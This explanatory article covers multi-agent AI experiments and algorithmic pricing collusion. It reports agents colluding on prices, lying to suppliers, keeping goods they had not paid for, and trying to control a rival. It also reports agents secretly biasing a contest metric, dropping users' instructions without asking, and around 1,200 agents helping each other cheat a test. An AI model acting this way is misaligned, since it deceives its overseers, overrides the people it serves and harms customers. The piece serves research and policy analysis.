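The 98% figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents would make peace. The researchers deliberately created the conflict, gave the agents enough control of the system to lock one another out, and included no manager who could notice. Every episode also used three copies of one model. If a Mythos 5 agent offered a truce to Opus 4.6 instead, it might lose its access.

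### A contest with no referee

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest. Each would build its own version of the program, and the best-performing version would replace the original. When the version written in Rust won, the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded.

The dispute was hard to settle by compromise because the agents treated the choice of language as all or nothing. This is the commitment problem again. All three do better by agreeing to a fair contest than by fighting, but nothing in the experiment stopped the losers from going back to sabotage.

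The losers conceded anyway, so the agreement held where theory predicts it could break down. But a few episodes among copies of one model are weak evidence that such agreements would hold elsewhere, and the four-hour limit gave the agents little time to reconsider.

The contest was not entirely fair either. The Rust agent looked for a performance measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and wrote in its private reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Even if the other agents had known this, they might have been better off accepting the contest. Suppose each agent values getting its own language at 9, loses 2 from continued sabotage, and has an equal chance of winning by force. Fighting is then worth 9/3 − 2 = 1 to each. If the chosen measure gave Rust a 70% chance and the others 15% each, the contest would still be worth 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 to each of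 the others. An agent that proposes the rules of a peaceful settlement can therefore keep much of the benefit of avoiding a fight.

The contest also decided which users' instructions would be dropped, though that decision belonged to the users. Two agents gave up their instructions because of a test that no user had chosen. The instructions were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed, but the users might have preferred to decide which two. A truce among agents can therefore fail the people they serve, and the outcome counts in Anthropic's experiment do not separate truces in which the agents called in a person from those in which they did not.

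### Sharing a limited resource

Anthropic also asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This is a social dilemma, although no agent received a table of payoffs. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system accepts requests at random. If one agent doubles its rate, its share of accepted jobs rises from 10% to about 18% (2/11). If all ten double their rates, each share returns to 10%, and the system spends more of its capacity rejecting requests. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that this would depend on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. A fixed limit on each agent's requests would not depend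 on either.

GovSim, an earlier simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, had shown language models exhausting shared resources. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double by the next month, up to that limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, which is less than the 60 tons they would need for a third catch.

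The best model of the time kept the shared resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other and when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did. Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiments with prosocial agents continue this line of research.

### Why similar agents can all fail together

If the agents are copies, asking what would happen if everyone did the same comes close to predicting what the others will do. Anthropic observed copies that did not make this prediction in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication. They all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs.

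Similarity between agents can lead to cooperation or defection. An agent that expects its copy to match its move has a selfish reason to cooperate, as most models did when they received a high similarity score. An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed will defect, and the copy will do the same.

Similarity also removes a safety margin that groups of different agents have. Suppose a shared service fails if at least five of its ten users overuse it on the same day, and each user does so on 10% of days. If the users decide independently, the service fails on about 0.16% of days. If they always make the same choice, it fails on 10% of days, about 60 times as often, even though each user overuses it no more than before.

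In other tasks, agents need to make different choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, over half of a group asked to create something impressive chose one of two kinds of project, and those with similar projects failed in similar ways. Chance can help, as it does on computer networks, where devices often wait a random time after their messages collide so that they do not collide again. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its tests because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

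Fewer conflicts do not always mean more cooperation, because agents can also avoid conflicts by working separately. In 12-hour projects with up to 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to shared code, but most conflicted with other changes or were never accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real sharing of code.

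### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the company Andon Labs, involves a more ordinary conflict of interest. It builds on the single-player *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent finds suppliers by email, negotiates prices and answers customers' complaints, and some suppliers try to cheat it. In Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. In the single-player version, Andon Labs tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts, so the agent is assigned the goal of profit rather than choosing its own.

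Agents have repeatedly responded by fixing prices. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article in which three models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the other two, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

If customers split evenly among sellers with equal prices, keeping the agreement earns each seller 65 cents on a third of the bottles, or about 22 cents per customer. If everyone buys from the cheapest machine, a seller that undercuts by one cent earns 64 cents per customer. The gain is large but should be brief, because the other two sellers can lower their prices as soon as they notice. With months of sales ahead, repeated-game theory would favour keeping the agreement for longer than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

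TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with rival agents. It still proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Other tactics aimed to control a rival. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This resembles extortion, which works best on a partner that has no alternatives. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that started price collusion.

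Arena shows whether agents can keep agreements with each other, but customers are better off if a cartel agreement collapses. Anthropic's agents also colluded in a separate pricing game, even without a private channel.

### Removing the training behind the misconduct

Part of this conduct came from training. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this inadvertently made the model more dishonest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, says the company removed that training. Andon Labs then found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct in the single-player test.

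Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. By contrast, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a Cooperative AI Foundation commentary, lists lies, illegal cartels, threats to rivals and refused refunds among Claude's habits in Arena and states that they disappeared once the training was gone.

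Opus 4.8 negotiated worse deals than Opus 4.7 and was easier to scam. At the highest effort setting, its average balance in the single-player test was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the setting below, it was $5,787, compared with $7,971. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Still, an owner who looked only at profit would have chosen Opus 4.7, the more dishonest model.

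Later versions broke the pattern in an unexpected way.

| Model | Single-player balance | Cartels in Arena | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | More than Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992–$5,787 | Some | None found |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None in four games | Yes |

Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, but it kept lying to suppliers. In one case, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it had actually paid. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, so faulty memory does not explain such cases. A model can evidently learn to refuse to collude without becoming honest in general.

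Giving up cartels cannot explain Opus 5.5's lower profit, because the single-player test has no rivals to collude with. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol also got the best Arena result in that round without a cartel, finishing with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol did lie to suppliers and keep goods it had not paid for. None of the competitors in those games formed a cartel, so the results do not show whether Opus 5.5 would refuse to collude with a rival as persistent as Opus 5.

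Models may also behave differently when they recognise a simulation. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time. Anthropic found only modest changes in the model's behaviour after suppressing its internal signs of suspecting a test. Neither finding comes from Arena. A model might behave better because it thinks somebody is grading it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the results could be biased in either direction.

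Anderson thinks that preparing agents for competition by teaching them to resist exploitation may make them more exploitative themselves, or so attached to their current goal that they resist correction. Anthropic is working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest.

Some evidence suggests that an agent can detect lies without lying itself. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a model made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could find contradictions, but nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose routes with about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. But the tested models had nothing to gain by lying, so the experiment could not show whether an agent that detects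 lies stays honest when lying would benefit it.

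## Pricing algorithms and deployed agents: cooperation at others' expense

Price-setting software provides the best field evidence on whether competing programs can keep cooperating. Companies have used it for years with real money at stake, and each program works for one seller's profit. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than a third of vendors in one sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing by 2015. Cooperation here means keeping prices high at customers' expense, as in the cartels of Vending-Bench Arena.

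### Programs that learned to charge more

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each left its price to a simple learning program. The programs could not communicate, had no instructions to collude and knew nothing about the market at first. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. For every combination of remembered prices and next price, it kept an estimate Q of how much that choice would eventually earn. After earning a profit π, it updated the estimate:

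new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + δ × best Q in the next period).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The programs chose prices at random at first and did so less often as they learned.

The pricing algorithms ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. In the main experiment, the average was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

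The firms' incentives form a social dilemma. Each unit costs 1 to make, and if both firms charge the competitive price of about 1.47, each earns 0.223 per period. If both charge 1.78, one of the prices the programs often settled on, each earns 0.323. A firm that then cuts its price to about 1.61 earns 0.355 until its rival responds. Under grim trigger, high prices are an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.323)/(0.355 − 0.223) ≈ 0.24,

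and the programs had a δ of 0.95.

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices up by waiting until learning had finished and then forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this retaliation made the original cut unprofitable, much as temporary punishment does in repeated-game theory. When the programs had no memory, and so could not retaliate, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

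### Punishment or incomplete learning

Pricing algorithms can keep prices high even when none of them punishes undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call collusion genuine if the threat of punishment sustains it, and spurious if the programs have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Genuine collusion can survive a rival that searches hard for a better strategy, while spurious collusion may last only until somebody finds one.

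Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and saw the same response to a price cut. But when they forced a program to raise its price, its rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. A strategy can punish any departure from the agreed price, but punishing a price increase is an odd way to discourage undercutting. In 914 pairs, every combination of starting prices led back to the same high price or cycle of prices. Since prices in these pairs would have recovered after any disturbance, their recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of punishment followed by forgiveness.

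Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also held each program's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable plan against it. A single price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best plan raised profits by an average of 17.5%. The programs therefore deterred the simple cut that Calvano and colleagues had tested, though not a more carefully planned deviation.

The two studies differ sharply here. Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium and that programs lost only 0.2% of profit on average by not playing their best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that check missed plans that require several deviations. Their shorter training also explains some of the gap. When they trained five pairs for as long as Calvano and colleagues had, the possible gain from deviating fell to 10.4%. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further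 before returning to the old price. This supports the punishment account, because a simple drift back would not explain the further cuts.

Whichever account is right, the cooperation depended heavily on the partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had earlier let newly paired programs keep learning, and cooperation collapsed at first, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

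### German petrol stations

In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Real firms might never wait that long, but commercial software has a head start because it trains on past sales data before it sets any prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened when such software reached Germany's petrol stations around 2017. German stations must report every price change immediately to a public register, but nobody publishes which stations use pricing software. The researchers had to infer it from four aspects of each station's behaviour:

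- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how fast it responded to rivals;
- how it responded to changes in crude oil prices;
- how it responded to local weather.

For each measure, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

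Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised the average margin, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, in which case they rose by almost 40%.

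Assad, Clark and colleagues' 2021 draft gives more detail, though it used three measures to identify adopters and counted about 30% of stations. When both stations in a two-station local market adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cuts at once, but not its price increases.

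Fast matching would explain why both stations needed the software. Undercutting wins extra customers only until the rival responds, so a response after five minutes instead of a day shortens the gain by a factor of 288. If only one station responds quickly, it can still gain by undercutting the slower one.

Other explanations remain possible. A brand might have changed its pricing policy or trained its managers when it bought the software, and the method could then attribute the effect of those changes to the software. Assad and colleagues also could not see whether neighbouring stations had the same software supplier, which might have coordinated their prices directly. Sellers may also respond quickly to a rival's price cut without colluding. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that, in the simulated market Calvano and colleagues used, a seller that cares only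 about its current profit would lower its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any of the companies broke the law.

Unlike a laboratory game, the petrol data come from a market where costs changed daily, drivers could go elsewhere, and owners were free to drop the software. Margins still rose and stayed up for a time. A trial lasting a few months would have missed the effect. It is much less certain how long the effect lasted, because the draft's data end in December 2018. If two stations adopted the software in mid-2017 and their margins began to rise a year later, the data cover only about six months of higher margins.

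### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no such training period, because it has already learned much about markets. In its work on groups of agents, Anthropic had three to eight of them play a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

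Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But ordinary competition can also produce identical prices, so the important figure is how far the prices stayed above 10, which Anthropic does not give.

Keppo, Li and colleagues measured prices against the competitive level in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Most of their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and could not talk to each other.

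| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| A patient model and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two models with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a simple learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Cooperation weakened when the sellers differed in patience, as repeated-game theory predicts, but not when they differed in ability, where the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Firms in a real market will differ in patience and data, so experiments with matched copies of a model probably overstate the danger of collusion there. But they may also understate it, because these sellers had no private channel, and Anthropic's agents used theirs almost immediately.

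Pricing agents can also earn similar profits with different strategies. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that played tit-for-tat, and it learned to keep prices high without ever punishing a price cut. Trained against a rival that cheated, the same model learned to match price cuts. When each version played a copy of itself, both earned about 96% of the extra profit a full cartel would earn, but only the second could make undercutting unprofitable, and it did so in four of nine training runs. In sales data, the first version's high prices would look equally stable until a seller willing to undercut them entered the market.

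### Tools that serve both purposes

Germany introduced its fuel price register in 2013 partly because officials worried about collusion. The register helps drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets pricing software detect every price cut immediately. Similarly, a shared log of deliveries protects honest traders from disputes, but it would also let a cartel check whether each member had kept to its quota.

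Contracts and deposits can also support cooperation at customers' expense. A deposit that a seller forfeits for breaking an agreement can enforce a minimum price just as well as a delivery date. The theorems about cooperation include only the payoffs of the agents in the game, so they leave out customers' losses.

Anderson warns that training agents to work together may make them collude more readily. Agents can also collude on things other than prices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation helped one another cheat on a test in July 2026. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

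### Allowing useful cooperation and preventing collusion

One way to distinguish collusion from other cooperation is by its effect on outsiders. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as an outcome in which the agents earn more, and a third party ends up worse off, than in the one-round equilibrium. Under this definition, two firms that agreed on a minimum price would be colluding, but two that shared datasets would not be if nobody else lost by it. Applying the definition requires estimating how outsiders would have fared without the cooperation, which is hard in a real market.

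The same paper proposes disrupting the retaliation that sustains collusion instead of targeting high prices directly. But if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, some programs keep prices high with little effective retaliation to disrupt. A general ban on retaliation would also do harm, because retaliation deters cheating in honest trade, so any such rule would have to apply only to prices.

Regulators could instead test pricing programs before firms use them. Clark and Ershov suggest running a program in simulated markets and flagging it if it responds to price cuts in a way that protects high prices. Tran and Yu's method similarly copies a running market, forces a price cut in the copy, and compares the copy with the original. This would detect the version of their model that matches price cuts, but not the version that never undercuts. A program that keeps learning could also change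 its behavior after passing the test.

Reading a language model's written reasoning is a weaker safeguard against collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' reasoning with how they set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still kept prices above the competitive level, so a model's pricing can be collusive even when its reasoning describes that pricing accurately.

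Courts have so far concentrated on the data that programs share. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and critics accused it of using landlords' confidential data to push rents up. The company settled with the US government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported, and WSOC-TV reports that a judge has approved the settlement. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

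- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- Confidential data used to train it must be at least 12 months old.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

A separate case by several states against RealPage and three landlords was still going ahead in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

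Keppo and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since prices fell when one seller had less data than the other. But the settlement takes data away from every landlord that uses the software, which differs from the change they tested. The settlement also would not have stopped Anthropic's agents, which matched prices using public listings. Clark and Ershov point out that most competition laws do not forbid a firm from adopting pricing software on its own, even if the programs then learn to keep prices high without communicating.

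Keppo and colleagues also recommend encouraging firms to use different kinds of algorithm. Changing agents' partners regularly might help too, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs did badly with unfamiliar ones, though programs that keep learning can rebuild their cooperation. Both measures may make it harder for agents to cooperate honestly with unfamiliar partners, as well as to collude with them.

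The same choice arises in human competition law, which permits some cooperation between rivals but bans cartels. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that US agencies are updating their guidelines on such collaboration for the first time since 2000. An operator of a marketplace for agents could draw a similar line by subject. It might enforce contracts about delivery dates and data quality but refuse any that set a minimum price. The agents could still try to get around this, for example by agreeing on a high delivery charge, so the operator would have to monitor the total price customers pay.
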